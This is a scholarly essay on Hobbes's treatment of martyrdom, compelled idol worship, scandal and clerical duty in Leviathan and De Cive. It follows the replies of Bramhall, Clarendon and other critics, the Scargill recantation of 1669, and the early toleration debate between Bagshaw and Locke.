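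The change affects what kind of wrong a denial of Christ would be. In *De Cive* Hobbes had called apostasy treason against God. This was already odd, because he had said in the preceding chapter that Christ's kingdom would begin only at the last judgment. In chapter 44 of *Leviathan*, he says that until Christ returns, people have no kings by covenant except their civil sovereigns. In chapter 43 he says that Christ made no new laws, and that the Bible's precepts are law only where a sovereign has made them so. Elsewhere they are counsel, which a man may "at his own peril" refuse without injustice. So a Christian who ignores the warning in Matthew breaks no law if his king is an infidel. But he still runs whatever risk Christ was warning him about, so Hobbes needed the example of Naaman to persuade him that the risk was small.

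## Leviathan on martyrs, pastors and the force of example

If a Christian may deny Christ in words to save his life, the Christians who chose to die instead seem to have died for nothing. Hobbes raises this objection himself in chapter 42, right after the example of the secret Muslim, when he asks whether all the martyrs in church history "have needlessly cast away their lives".

An English author could not easily say that the martyrs had died needlessly. Many parish churches kept a copy of John Foxe's *Acts and Monuments* (1563), which described how Mary I's government had burned nearly three hundred Protestants, and readers revered the dead as martyrs. But if Hobbes praised them for refusing the Mass, he would encourage other people to disobey other commands. He avoids both positions by defining "martyr" so narrowly that very few of the people in Foxe's book could qualify.

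### A witness to the resurrection

The word "martyr" comes from the Greek for a witness, and in *Leviathan* Hobbes takes it literally. He defines a martyr as "a witness of the resurrection of Jesus the Messiah". He cites Acts 1:21–22, where Peter says that Judas's replacement must be a man who kept company with the apostles from Jesus's baptism until his ascension, so that he can join them as a witness of the resurrection. Hobbes adds that a witness must have seen what he testifies to. Only the original disciples, who knew Jesus before his death and saw him afterwards, can therefore be martyrs of Christ in the full sense. Later preachers can only repeat the testimony of others, so Hobbes calls them "second martyrs", or martyrs of Christ's witnesses.

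Hobbes says a martyr needs a calling as well as having seen or heard of the resurrection. Christ gave the apostles and the seventy disciples authority to preach, but he did not send everyone who believed. Hobbes concludes that nobody can be a martyr of either degree without a warrant to preach to infidels and convert them, since people who already believe do not need a witness. He notes that Christ sent his disciples out as sheep among wolves, "not as sheep to other sheep". It follows that a martyr would have nobody to witness to in a country where everyone is a Christian.

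The testimony must also concern the one necessary article, that Jesus is the Christ. Hobbes says nobody has to die for "every tenet that serveth the ambition or profit of the clergy", and that a man who defies the law to defend doctrines he has drawn from the Bible himself, or taken from a private teacher, is very far from being a martyr. For Hobbes the testimony makes the martyr, "whether he be put to death for his testimony, or not", though most people would have made death the first condition.

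Other Christians had separated martyrdom from death long before Hobbes. An essay published by the SSRC, an American research council, points out that Christian communities have quite often understood martyrdom in ways that did not require death, and mentions the third-century North African poet Commodian. In seventeenth-century England, people also used the word for those who bore illness or loss patiently. These Christians wanted to honour more people as martyrs, whereas Hobbes wanted to restrict the title.

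His definition does not fit the Bible as well as he suggests. In Acts 22:20, in the King James version, Paul recalls the shedding of the blood of "thy martyr Stephen", and nothing in Acts suggests that Stephen had followed Jesus during Jesus's life. Paul had not followed him either, yet a few verses earlier he learns that he is to be Christ's witness to all men. Hobbes has treated the qualifications for one vacant post as the definition of "martyr". He could reply that Stephen and Paul were at least martyrs of the second degree, because both preached Christ to people who denied him. That reply would do little damage to his political conclusions, which depend much more on the calling and the single article than on what a martyr had seen.

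### An apostle, a missionary and a blind woman in Derby

The apostle James, whom King Herod killed with the sword in Acts 12, meets all of Hobbes's conditions for martyrdom. So does the apostle John, who according to tradition died of old age, because Hobbes's definition does not depend on how a person died.

Suppose a church sends a monk to tell a pagan people that Christ has risen, and they kill him. For Hobbes, he is a martyr of the second degree. Hobbes is less clear about a monk who goes without anyone's authority. He first says that a self-appointed preacher is a witness "and consequently a martyr", but in the next sentence he says that no one can be a martyr without a warrant. He is clear, however, that the volunteer is not obliged to die, because nobody asked him to preach, and that he should not complain if he misses a reward from "those that never set him on work".

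Hobbes requires a martyr to have a warrant to preach and to be sent to unbelievers. Edmund Campion would not have met the second requirement. The Jesuits sent him to England, where the government executed him in 1581, but he had gone mainly to minister to Catholics, who already believed that Jesus was the Christ, under a queen who professed the same.

The laypeople in Foxe's book fit the definition even less. Joan Waste was a poor blind woman in Derby who saved up for a New Testament and got her neighbours to read it to her. The authorities burned her in 1556 because she would not say that the bread and wine of the sacrament became Christ's body and blood. She had no commission to preach, and her judges did not doubt that Jesus was the Christ. Hobbes does not discuss her, but by the standard of chapter 42 she had no duty to die.

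That comes close to saying that she cast away her life needlessly. Hobbes never quite says so, because he answers the question of whether the martyrs' deaths were necessary by explaining who deserves to be called a martyr. Readers have to infer his answer for most of them.

First Things' *Hobbes on Heroes* quotes the political scientist Laurie Bagby, who thinks Hobbes wanted to undermine any idea of heroism because it contradicts his insistence that the fear of death should be decisive. Chapter 42 fits this reading well, since a man who hopes posterity will call him a martyr has one less reason to defy the king if he would not qualify as one. Chapter 45 fits it much less well, because Hobbes says there that an unlearned man who had the fortitude to die would do better than one who bowed to an idol. He seems to have wanted to discourage people from dying for disputed doctrines without denying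 that it takes courage to die for Christ.

### Scandalous worship

The same chapter puts a further limit on compelled worship. Hobbes has already argued that a man who worships an idol under threat of death is not an idolater, because his gesture is no sign of what he thinks. But some people may misread the gesture. Hobbes calls worship that misleads them "scandalous", meaning that it sets a trap for them. Such worship is only "seeming", but the man can still be guilty of a sin even if he heartily detests the idol.

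Whether a man is guilty for honouring an idol out of fear depends on who he is. If he is a lawfully called pastor, or otherwise has a great reputation for knowledge, his admirers will conclude that the act is lawful in itself. He escapes blame only if he makes "his fear and unwillingness to it as evident as the worship". An obscure man has no such duty, because anyone who copies him "had no cause to follow such example" and is only looking for an excuse. Hobbes is using a traditional distinction between giving scandal, by conduct likely to mislead, and taking it without good reason.

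Thomas Cranmer, the Protestant archbishop whom Mary imprisoned, shows how the rule would work. Early in 1556 he signed several recantations, and the government had them printed. By Hobbes's standard this was scandal given, because readers saw the most learned Protestant in England accept the pope without seeing the conditions in which he had signed. When Cranmer was due to repeat his recantation in public, he instead told the crowd that he had signed for fear of death, and he later held his right hand in the fire first because it had written the words. This made his unwillingness as evident as his submission, but he did it only after he knew he would die anyway.

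Scandal was a familiar subject when Hobbes wrote. *Of Scandal*, a tract that had reached its second edition at Oxford in 1646, told readers to learn the word's meaning from Scripture, since pagan authors did not use it. Others had already said that the learned carried a special responsibility. The Elizabethan puritan Brightman complains, in a passage printed in *Thomas Brightman on scandal*, that careless ministers weaken people's piety "by the example of such as are counted wise and learned". But he thinks that wicked Christians of every sort give scandal, especially those who were once zealous and have since grown unsound or dissolute, whereas Hobbes excuses nearly all of them.

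He does so by assuming that people imitate only those whose learning they respect. Persons had been more realistic when he warned that a gentleman who attended the Protestant service would draw his wife, children and servants after him. They could follow him without thinking him a theologian. Hobbes's own account of belief adds to the problem. In chapter 43 he says that faith comes from hearing those whom the law appoints to teach us, and he names "our parents in their houses" alongside pastors in their churches. A child who watches his father bow to an idol surely has as good a reason to follow him as a parishioner has to follow the vicar. If so, the special duty extends to most heads of households, and far fewer people can use Naaman's liberty without taking precautions.

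Hobbes's exception for visible unwillingness also conflicts with the view of Persons, who thought that such a protest only made a churchgoer's sin worse. For Hobbes, the act is wrong only because of what others may learn from it, so a protest that corrects their impression removes the sin. His view is more consistent than Persons's if one grants that the compelled gesture is innocent, which Persons did not.

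Holden describes the God whom Hobbes finds in Scripture as "perfectly relaxed" about public worship of graven images. That fairly describes Naaman's case, but Hobbes's God is less permissive when the worshipper is a bishop.

### Whether the pastor's bow is the sovereign's act

All this is hard to reconcile with chapter 42, where Hobbes says that when a subject acts under compulsion, the act is his sovereign's. If the pastor's bow is the king's act, the king should also answer for the people it misleads.

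Part of the difficulty disappears if the pastor's fault is his silence. Suppose robbers force a well-known physician to drink worthless medicine in the marketplace. Nobody can blame him for drinking it. But if he smiles, says nothing afterwards and lets his patients buy the same medicine, he is partly responsible for what happens to them. The king likewise ordered the pastor to bow, but did not order him to let people think he approves.

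An intelligent persecutor would also order the pastor to bow cheerfully and read out his recantation as though he meant it. By the rule in chapter 42, this performance would also be the king's act, and the pastor could mislead the whole town without sinning. Chapter 45 plainly does not allow this. The pastor must let the town see that he does not mean it, so he has to disobey at least that part of the order.

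The rule about pastors is also hard to reconcile with a passage two pages earlier, where Hobbes says that a man whom the king terrifies into worshipping him as a god gives no scandal, "how wise or learned soever he be", because onlookers can tell that he acts from fear. If learned men give no scandal under threat of death, it is odd that a pastor does. The passages would be consistent if scandal depended on whether people knew about the threat. A crowd that sees the soldiers learns nothing about the pastor's beliefs from his bow, but a congregation fifty miles away that hears only that he bowed may think he was sincere. Hobbes does not make this distinction, however, and he condemns the pastor who bows on pain of death without considering who was watching.

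Chapter 45 therefore gives a better account of compelled worship than chapter 42 does. In chapter 45, everything depends on what other people infer from the act, and they can infer a great deal from a pastor's bow but nothing from the same bow by a ploughman in his flock. Chapter 42's flat statement that the act is "not his, but his sovereign's" does not account for that difference. It also does not explain why the ploughman would do better to die, since he would have no act of his own to improve on if the bow were entirely the king's.

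### The pastor's duty to refuse

Visible reluctance clears a learned man of scandal, but it may not be enough for every clergyman. Hobbes says that a pastor who "has undertaken to teach Christ's doctrine to all nations" and worships an idol to save his life commits "a perfidious forsaking of his charge" as well as a sinful scandal. A preacher who tells pagans that Christ is king and then bows to their god with obvious reluctance has misled nobody about his opinions, but he has still stopped doing what he was sent to do.

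Chapter 42 supports the same conclusion. Hobbes says that a self-appointed preacher, having no calling, is not obliged to suffer death, which implies that a preacher with a calling is. Some clergy therefore have a duty to disobey that laypeople lack, and it can require them to die.

This duty is surprising in Hobbes, who held that nobody can be bound to give up the defence of his own life. The nearest parallel is the soldier's duty in chapter 21. Hobbes allows a naturally timid man to avoid battle without injustice, but a man who has enlisted or taken the king's money can no longer plead timidity and must not run away without his captain's leave. The missionary also volunteered for dangerous work, which is presumably why Hobbes calls his desertion perfidious, meaning a breach of faith.

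The parallel between soldier and pastor fails in one respect, because a soldier who stands his ground is obeying his sovereign, while a pastor who refuses to worship an idol is disobeying his. Hobbes holds in chapter 14 that an earlier covenant voids a later, contrary one. If a man born under an infidel king has already covenanted to obey him, it is not clear how he can later bind himself to preach against the king's orders. Hobbes agrees that anyone who knows a command is God's should obey it, and the apostles received their commission from Christ in person. But a later pastor receives his commission from a church, and Hobbes insists that churches cannot command anyone without civil authority.

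The duty makes most sense for a missionary whom a Christian sovereign sends abroad, since he owed that sovereign obedience first. It makes less sense for a native pastor, although Hobbes's words cover him too. Hobbes probably thought that anyone who accepts such an office has a duty to the people he teaches not to abandon the office when it becomes dangerous. That is a respectable reason, but Hobbes does not derive it from the covenant.

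The pastor's duty gives him no power over anyone else, whatever its basis. Hobbes compares preaching to the work of a crier who proclaims a king, and a crier "hath not right to command any man". The pastor may refuse to bow and die for it, but he may not order his congregation to refuse, and they may go on bowing.

A persecutor could take advantage of the pastor's special duty. In 258 the Roman emperor Valerian ordered the execution of bishops, priests and deacons. If the Christians of his empire had followed Hobbes, the clergy would have died and their congregations would have sacrificed when told to. More people would have survived, but the duty that protected them from a pastor's bad example would also have left them with nobody to teach them, and Hobbes thought that faith ordinarily comes from teachers.

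Under a Christian sovereign the duty almost disappears. Hobbes calls such a sovereign the supreme pastor and gives him the authority to examine doctrines. A minister who thinks that kneeling at the altar rail is idolatrous therefore cannot defend his refusal as care for his parishioners, because the king has already decided that the practice is not idolatrous. The king could also dismiss him. Under an idolatrous king, however, dismissal would not end the minister's responsibility, since the rule about scandal covers anyone "of whose knowledge there is a great opinion", and a king cannot take away that reputation by removing him from his post.

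### Doing well and doing better

Hobbes considers two courses acceptable for the layman, but thinks one is better. The fourteenth of the Church of England's Thirty-Nine Articles condemned the idea of good works "over and above" what God commands, which Catholics used to explain the special merit of monks and saints. Hobbes can come near to this idea because he treats much of what Christ taught as advice, including the saying about not fearing those who kill the body. A person who declines good advice may break no law and still do less well than one who takes it.

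The ranking changes the verdict on Joan Waste. Hobbes says in chapter 45 that adoring the bread of the sacrament is idolatry unless Christ's words "This is my body" mean that the bread really becomes his body, and he plainly did not think they did. If that is right, Mary's government threatened an unlearned woman with death unless she joined in worshipping an idol. Under chapter 42 she is no martyr and had no need to die. She would have done well to comply, but under chapter 45 it was nobler to refuse and die. The two judgments are compatible, but a reader who knew only the first would greatly underestimate Hobbes's respect for her.

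Hobbes is less consistent about whether people who endanger themselves for their faith can expect a reward. The volunteer preacher in chapter 42 may lose the reward he hopes for, but in chapter 43 ordinary Christians who endanger themselves under an infidel king "ought to expect their reward in heaven". Perhaps Hobbes thought God would reward people who refuse a king's order to deny Christ, but not those who seek out danger by taking up an office that nobody gave them.

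Given how much weight Hobbes puts on self-preservation, he also has to explain how anyone could choose martyrdom, the better course. Alexandra Chadwick takes up this problem in *Hobbes on the Motives of Martyrs* (2018), since Hobbes accepts that a desire for eternal life can lead people to harm their bodies. The choice is partly explained by the fact that a man who is certain of rising again does not think he is giving up his life for good. But Hobbes places the resurrection at the end of the world, while the execution is imminent. On his view, most people will feel the nearer fear more strongly, which is a good reason not to make martyrdom a general duty.

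In chapter 43 Hobbes nevertheless says that a man who is "not glad of any just occasion of martyrdom" lacks the faith he professes. He is accusing only people who have already defied their king. If the charge applied to everyone, it would cancel Naaman's liberty, because a Christian who bowed to save his life would show by his reluctance to die that he had no inward faith. The occasion must also be "just", which by the standard of chapter 42 requires a warrant to preach, an audience of unbelievers and a denial that Jesus is the Christ. A fisherman whom an infidel king orders to bow has no such warrant, so his fear of dying proves nothing about his faith.

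## Critics of the doctrine and Hobbes's defence, 1651 to 1682

Hobbes's critics quoted and attacked the sentences in which he allowed a Christian to deny Christ with his tongue. They took little notice of the pastor's duty to refuse, or of Hobbes's remark that an unlearned man would do better to die than to bow.

John Bramhall, the bishop of Derry, criticised the doctrine in *The Catching of Leviathan* (1658). He was living in exile and had already quarrelled with Hobbes over free will. Jackson (2009), in *Castigations of Hobbes's Animadversions and The Catching of Leviathan, 1657–1658*, suggests that Bramhall wanted above all to vindicate the church of Charles I's reign, and may have thought of Hobbes as one enemy among many. Hobbes answered about ten years later, after Bramhall had died. *An Answer to a Book Published by Dr. Bramhall* prints the bishop's objections one at a time, each followed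 by Hobbes's reply. Hobbes explains that he had first heard of the book only three months earlier, "so little talk there was of his Lordship's writings". The *Answer* was published in 1682, three years after Hobbes died.

The Earl of Clarendon, Charles II's chief minister until 1667, wrote *A Survey of Mr Hobbes His Leviathan* during his second exile. He finished it at Montpellier in April 1670, and it was published in 1676. Clarendon had known Hobbes for decades. In Paris, shortly before *Leviathan* came out, he asked Hobbes why he would publish such doctrine, and Hobbes answered, half in jest, "The truth is, I have a mind to go home."

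The preface to *Heaven upon earth in the serene tranquillity and calm composure*, a book of sermons on conscience by the Scottish minister James Durham, contains another attack. Durham died in 1658, and the catalogue record for the 1685 Edinburgh edition lists a second contributor only as "J. C.", probably John Carstairs, Durham's brother-in-law, who edited several of his books. If Carstairs wrote the preface for that edition, Hobbes was already dead and could not answer it.

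### Elisha, Peter and Daniel

J. C. denies that the story of Naaman gives Hobbes any precedent. "The prophet allowed no such thing", he writes in the preface to Durham. He mentions that some learned men think Naaman was confessing past worship, but he does not rely on them. He argues instead from Hobbes's concession that bowing to Rimmon denied the true God as much as speech would have. If so, Naaman must have known that he was asking leave to sin, and a prophet could not have granted it. On this reading, Elisha wished him well in general terms and left the request unanswered.

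Hobbes had invited this argument by treating the bow as so serious. But J. C., like the earlier Protestant annotators, cannot easily explain why Elisha did not object.

Bramhall cites other biblical figures and does not discuss Elisha. If Hobbes is right, he asks, why did Peter weep so bitterly after denying Christ to save his life? "It seems he was not acquainted with these Hobbian principles." He also asks how much wiser Hobbes is than Daniel, who went to the lions' den, or the three young men who went into Nebuchadnezzar's furnace, for disobeying their sovereigns' decrees about worship.

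Hobbes admits that the bishop has quoted him more or less fairly, but says that he never allowed everyone to deny Christ with the tongue. He quotes the passage from chapter 45 about the unlearned man and the pastor, and applies it to Peter, who he says sinned because he was an apostle. Anyone who now undertakes to preach against the pope's power would also sin if he gave up his commission "for fear of the fire", but Hobbes says it would be no sin "in a mere traveller". He accepts that Daniel and the three young men were worthy champions of true religion, but says that "God requireth not of every man to be a champion".

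The reply about Peter is consistent with chapter 45, and Bramhall should have expected it. It also widens the preacher's duty. *Leviathan* requires nobody to die in a dispute about the power of the clergy, but the *Answer* requires the preacher to face the fire over one. Hobbes seems to care less about the doctrine here than about the commission, since a man who has accepted the job of preaching against Rome may not drop it when it becomes dangerous.

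Daniel's three companions are a harder case for Hobbes. They were Babylonian officials whom nobody had sent to preach, so by the rule for unlearned laymen, or something close to it, they could have bowed to the image. Hobbes praises their courage without calling it a duty. But God's covenant with Israel expressly forbade them to bow to images, and Hobbes could have used this to distinguish them from Naaman, a Syrian who had never been under it.

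The distinction would have created a problem for Hobbes, though. A page later he says that the Scriptures are a law by pact "to us who have been baptised into the covenant", and only an invitation to everyone else. If baptism binds a Christian as the covenant bound Israel, an English Christian in front of an idol is more like the three men in Babylon than like Naaman.

### Suffering as a kind of obedience

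Bramhall complains that Hobbes's view of idolatry lets a man "value his own life or his limbs more than his God", and he thinks Hobbes must believe that all true worship is internal. Hobbes easily answers the second charge, since he had defined worship as the outward sign of inward honour. He calls the rest a cavil. But a man who bows to an idol to stay alive has put his life ahead of something else, and Hobbes's definition of worship does not settle whether he was right to do so.

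Neither Bramhall nor Clarendon wanted Christians to rebel. Bramhall says that a subject must acquiesce even in unjust laws, and may oppose them only by prayers, tears and, at most, flight. In doubtful cases he presumes that the king is right. In plain cases the subject must obey God, and the law then binds him "to suffer for the testimony of a good conscience". Clarendon is stricter. He says that private conscience cannot justify refusing a duty that the law lays down. A man who still thinks the act sinful submits to the penalty, "which is still obedience", or moves elsewhere.

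This is the passive obedience that Hobbes had taught in *De Cive*. Bramhall knew this, and quotes Hobbes's words about going to Christ by martyrdom back at him. He fears that Hobbes wrote them "in jest", because Hobbes also says there is no reward in heaven and that only people who knew Christ on earth can be martyrs. Both charges are a little unfair, since Hobbes expected the saints to enjoy eternal life on earth after the resurrection and allowed for martyrs of a second degree.

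Hobbes denies that Bramhall's middle course exists. Bramhall grants that a subject may not oppose an erroneous law. Hobbes answers that a man who refuses to do what the law commands has broken it, and that "between breaking and opposing the law itself there is no difference". In one way Hobbes allows more resistance than Bramhall, since he repeats that a condemned thief may fight the officers who come for him.

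This shows that Bramhall worded his point loosely, but it does not refute him. Bramhall, like Clarendon, holds that a subject can satisfy the law either by doing what it requires or by bearing the punishment. Hobbes had come close to this view in the *Elements*, and he never explains in his reply to Bramhall's rule why that was a mistake.

Bramhall also rejects the example of the secret Muslim. He says Hobbes knows so little of case divinity, the study of hard moral cases, that he cannot tell an erroneous conscience from a rightly informed one. Hobbes cheerfully admits he is ignorant of case divinity, which he thinks popes and schoolmen invented to rule people's consciences. He says such cases should rest only on Scripture and natural equity.

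Bramhall's distinction settles less than he thinks, because it shows which man has the true religion but not what the Muslim should do when his sovereign sends him to church. Clarendon remarks that very good divines think it a sin to act against one's conscience even when it is mistaken. If they are right, the Muslim who attends church sins too, and his sovereign has made him do so.

### Who bears the risk

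Bramhall and Clarendon both cite Peter's words about obeying God before men against Hobbes. Hobbes had said in *Leviathan* that the text applies in God's kingdom by covenant and not in his kingdom by nature. Clarendon says that this answer needs a commentary more than the text does. Hobbes explains his position in the *Answer*. He says nobody denies that it is always better to obey God, but a divine law obliges people only once they know that God commanded it, and people disagree about what the Bible commands. He asks who should settle the matter and rejects Bramhall, divines in general, and any assembly of bishops sitting without the king's authority, which leaves the king.

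Hobbes rejects the divines because they can offer no security against the loss of his eternal life. He asks whether, with the Scripture in front of him, he is obliged "to venture my eternal life upon their interpretation". He compares this to signing for another man's debt, which a prudent man would do only if somebody solvent promised to make good his losses, and no theologian can make good the loss of a soul.

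No king can guarantee that his reading of the Bible is correct either. If lack of security is a good reason to refuse the bishops' reading, it is an equally good reason to refuse the king's, and a parishioner who thinks his prayer book idolatrous could raise Hobbes's objection against the king. Hobbes would reply that the parishioner has promised to obey the king but has promised the divines nothing. That explains why the parishioner owes the king obedience, but it does not give the king's interpretation the safety that Hobbes had demanded of the bishops'.

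Hobbes thinks the question will hardly arise under a Christian king who makes laws about worship with the advice of his bishops. If they show him that a law contradicts God's, he will surely mend it, "for else he is no professor of Christ's doctrine". This argument resembles the claim in *De Cive* that no Christian king can order a denial of Christ, and it has the same weakness, because it protects the subject only from a king who knows that he is wrong.

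Clarendon questions the doctrine's account of inward faith, which the other critics mostly left alone. If an infidel sovereign forbids his subjects to treat the New Testament as Scripture, Hobbes will say that they can still believe in their hearts, as Naaman did. Clarendon asks how they will come to believe without the only book that contains the evidence. Naaman had at least met the prophet. Hobbes's own view that faith ordinarily comes from teaching strengthens the objection.

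Clarendon also asks what affection a subject could have for a king who makes him renounce his Saviour. He answers that the king would have to be content with a "mere verbal affection". A sovereign who has taught his people to say whatever he likes about Christ without meaning it has reason to doubt their professions of loyalty too.

In the preface to Durham, J. C. objects that Hobbes would turn the martyrs into "a company of silly fools". As far as J. C. knows, no Catholic ruler had ever ordered a Protestant to say that he did not believe in Christ; they had ordered smaller things. If a Christian may say even that at his sovereign's command, then the Protestants who were burned could have complied with everything their rulers asked. Hobbes never answered this objection directly, and he nearly concedes it in his definition of a martyr.

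### Lies and oaths

J. C. says that the doctrine gives wide scope for "juggling in the matters of God". He argues that if people may say one thing and resolve another in their hearts, nobody can rely on anyone's oaths, covenants or bargains. Since everyone detests such double dealing over trifles like money, he thinks it far worse where God's honour is at stake.

If the date is right, J. C. was writing in a country where this was a practical matter. Late in 1684 the Scottish Privy Council had ordered the immediate execution of anyone who refused to disown a militant Presbyterian manifesto on oath. J. C. had no sympathy with the militants, and elsewhere in the preface to Durham he says that people who teach disobedience to magistrates are not true Presbyterians. But he could see that a militant who had read Hobbes might simply take the oath and escape execution.

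Hobbes has a fair reply to part of this. He lets a subject profess a belief he does not hold, but that does not let him break a promise. On Hobbes's theory, a covenant binds a man because he has given outward signs of agreeing to it, whatever he privately thought, so a merchant cannot escape a contract by saying that he never meant to agree. J. C. fails to distinguish false profession from promise-breaking. A Christian who recites a creed he does not believe must still pay for the corn he has agreed to buy.

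The distinction holds less well for oaths, because an oath calls on God to punish the swearer if he lies, and it reassures other people only if they think he fears God. Hobbes accepts this in the *Answer*, where he says that no lawful punishment is too great for a man who denies God aloud, because people cannot live in a commonwealth "with men, to whose oaths we cannot reasonably give credit". But an atheist who follows Hobbes's advice will never deny God aloud. He will pray and take oaths like everyone else, and his neighbours will believe his oaths.

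The best defence against the charge of lying was that a compelled denial deceives nobody who knows about the threat. But the more this excuses the speaker, the less whoever demanded the denial can learn from it about what he believes. This does not matter to a ruler who wants only obedience, but a ruler who wants to know whether a man has really changed his mind cannot find out by forcing him to answer.

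### The recantation of Daniel Scargill

The University of Cambridge faced this problem in 1669. *Hobbism in the Later 1660s* (Parkin, 1999) describes the case of Daniel Scargill, who became a fellow of Corpus Christi College at twenty. His teachers had encouraged his interest in the new natural philosophy, but he took it further than they liked. In university disputations he argued that the origin of the world could be explained mechanically and that moral justice is founded on civil law. When a professor of divinity pointed out that some of his theses differed from Hobbes's, Scargill replied that in those places "Mr Hobbs canted".

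The university court suspended Scargill in December 1668. Some of his colleagues then collected stories about his gaming tables, his morning pint of sack and a drunken quarrel at King's Lynn in which somebody drew a sword, and in March the court expelled him. He went to London and came back with the support of the king, who ordered the university by letter to restore him and suggested that he recant. The court amended his draft recantation several times, and he read it out in Great St Mary's, the university church, on 25 July 1669.

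In *The Recantation of Daniel Scargill*, printed in London the same year, Scargill says that the devil had filled him with conceit of his own wit and that he had gloried in being "an Hobbist and an Atheist". He renounces the opinions that all right of dominion is founded only in power and that subjects must obey the magistrate even against God's moral laws. The recantation may not have shown what he believed, because he had confessed to following a philosopher who thought that subjects should say what their superiors told them to say.

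Whoever wrote Scargill's recantation saw that it might be taken as mere outward obedience. In it, Scargill asks his hearers not to mistake his confession for "an act of civil obedience", made on his former principles and contrary to his inward thoughts. He calls God to witness that he loathes such practices as the most damnable hypocrisy. He says that people who hold those principles can "delude and defeat all oaths", will side with any usurper when it suits them, and deserve no trust in any college, city or kingdom. He adds that no opinion about self-preservation can release him from his duty to speak sincerely now. He ends by saying that he recants freely and not at anyone's command.

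That last statement was hard to believe from a man whom the court had told to write a recantation. The rest does not show whether he was sincere, because an insincere Hobbist whose superiors had asked for it would say the same things as a sincere penitent. If he was willing to make a false confession, he would also be willing to swear that it was true, so a further oath would not have helped the court.

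Parkin thinks that the added paragraph undermines the whole text, because it reminds everyone that a recanting Hobbist is unreliable, and that Scargill may have got the better of the people who made him recant. The fellows of Scargill's college argued against having him back, and cited the paragraph as a reason why they could not take the recantation seriously. The master also reported that Scargill had flippantly called the final version his "evensong" on his way to have it approved.

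Hobbes would probably have said that the university had asked for the wrong thing. Under the rule against inquisition in chapter 46, Cambridge could have required Scargill to stop defending Hobbist theses, and punished him if he started again, without needing to know what he believed. This is sensible advice, but it makes one of Hobbes's own aims harder to achieve. He wanted the universities to teach the grounds of sovereignty so that students would believe them, and a tutor who recites the official doctrine without conviction is not likely to convince many students.

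The following spring, Clarendon warned that if Hobbes repeated his errors under the restored monarchy, the king might suppress his book and order him to make "a public recantation". It is hard to see what use that would have been. *Leviathan* allows subjects to profess what they do not believe when their sovereign commands it, so Hobbes could have recanted the whole book at the king's order and still been following its doctrine.

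### What Hobbes changed in old age

Hobbes had some reason to fear that he might be punished for his views. In October 1666 the House of Commons passed a resolution meant to lead to action against *Leviathan*. *Chief of the Ways of God* repeats the historian Philip Milton's judgment that Hobbes imagined the danger to be much greater than it was, and that the resolution fell well short of a charge of heresy. But a bill against atheism reached the Lords a year later, and although it never became law, Parkin says it would have made first offenders pay a fine and recant in public.

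Hobbes, who turned eighty in 1668, wrote a great deal in response. *Baiting the Bear* dates the *Answer*, the *Historical Narration concerning Heresy* and a heavily revised Latin *Leviathan* to between 1667 and 1671. The Latin edition added an appendix of three dialogues, on the Nicene Creed, on heresy and on objections to the book. Hobbes also now left less room for variety in outward worship. In 1651 he had written that the English were back to the independency of the first Christians, each following whichever minister he liked best, and that this was "perhaps the best" if it caused no contention. Bejan notes in *Difference without Disagreement* that the Latin version omits this passage, and that *Behemoth*, from the same years, condemns any degree of independency in religion as an invitation to discord.

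In the *Historical Narration* Hobbes traces how "heresy", once a harmless name for a private opinion, became the name of a crime. He says that English law did not put heretics to death until the reign of Henry IV, who had needed the clergy's goodwill to gain the crown. On his account, the burnings began in return for political support. The Protestants who died under Mary were condemned under a revived form of the same law. Its origin makes their judges look worse, but does not make the Protestants martyrs by the standard of chapter 42. The history is an argument against punishing opinions, but it does not imply that a subject should refuse to profess one when his sovereign orders it.

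Hobbes conceded nothing on Naaman's liberty. When Bramhall accuses him of letting subjects deny Christ at their sovereign's command, he does not withdraw the passage, and in another reply he says that he allows it in some cases and to some men. He puts the exceptions first, whereas *Leviathan* had put them three chapters after the doctrine, and this makes the doctrine sound milder. But one sentence makes it harsher. In 1651 Christians under an infidel king were permitted to conform and could hope for a reward if they refused. In the *Answer* Hobbes says that the apostles teach that the laws of infidels "are to be obeyed", with faith kept in the heart, and calls this "an obedience easily performed". The example of Peter and John, whom the council in Jerusalem had flogged for preaching, counts against this.

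Hobbes himself promises to say nothing in matters of faith that the Church of England forbids, except "that Jesus Christ the Son of God died for my sins". Under his own theory, however, an ordinary layman could keep quiet even about that. He may have meant that he would show the fortitude he had praised in others, though no English bishop was likely to forbid him to say it.

He makes a more revealing remark about the burial service, in which the priest says that God has taken the dead person's soul to himself. Hobbes thought that souls do not exist apart from bodies and that the dead stay dead until the resurrection. He concedes that the church has authorized the words, but is sorry that he could not say the same "without deserting the sense of Scripture and mine own conscience". He broke none of his own rules, since nobody had ordered him to say the words and, as he points out, the church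 does not claim to be above Scripture. But he had told Christians that they could deny Christ aloud without harming their faith, and at eighty he was unwilling to say a line from the prayer book because he did not believe it.

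## Spinoza, Locke and the case for free worship, 1660 to 1700

Hobbes's clerical critics thought he was wrong about Elisha, Peter or the martyrs, but few disputed that nobody can believe on command. Several other writers accepted this but wanted more outward freedom than Hobbes allowed. John Locke became the best known of them, though he had at first opposed such freedom.

### Bagshaw and the young Locke

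When Charles II returned in 1660 the bishops came back too, and for two years nobody knew how strictly they would enforce the old ceremonies. Edward Bagshaw, a clergyman at Christ Church, Oxford, argued in *The Great Question Concerning Things Indifferent in Religious Worship* (1660) that no ruler could impose "things indifferent", meaning practices that God neither commands nor forbids. His examples included the white surplice, the sign of the cross at baptism and kneeling for communion.

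In *The Second Part of the Great Question Concerning Things Indifferent* (1661), Bagshaw asked what people should do once a ruler had imposed indifferent ceremonies. He thought parishioners could attend them without harm, as Elijah had watched the priests of Baal, but ministers must refuse, because they had to perform them. Some of Bagshaw's friends urged ministers to conform so that they could go on preaching. He replied that Paul had made converts from prison, and that in such a case "God calls for suffering, and not for submitting".

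Bagshaw also considered the argument that Christian liberty is only a liberty of judgment, so rulers may control what people do in church. He answered that nobody can control another person's judgment, and that being free to judge without being free to act accordingly is "vain and ludicrous". He added that a man who always does outwardly what he inwardly rejects is a hypocrite. Hobbes had told subjects that their inward freedom was safe because no ruler could touch it, but Bagshaw thought it was worth little for the same reason.

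Locke, who was twenty-eight and taught at the same college, wrote a reply to Bagshaw's first pamphlet and then a more systematic essay in Latin, but published neither. Bagshaw had asked who would want another man to impose on his conscience, and Locke replied by asking who would want to pay taxes. He said that a ruler who had to satisfy every conscience would need "not a power to make laws but worlds", a remark quoted in *Independent Judgment of Conscience, Public Order and Public Interest*.

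Locke thought a ruler could bind the will without binding the judgment. If the law requires a man to kneel but not to believe that kneeling is necessary, his conscience is still free. Locke says that "the heart may lift up to heaven, whilst the body bows" (quoted in Brown, *John Locke on Religious Toleration*, 2018). Maurice Cranston, one of his biographers, thought Locke had cribbed the argument from Hobbes.

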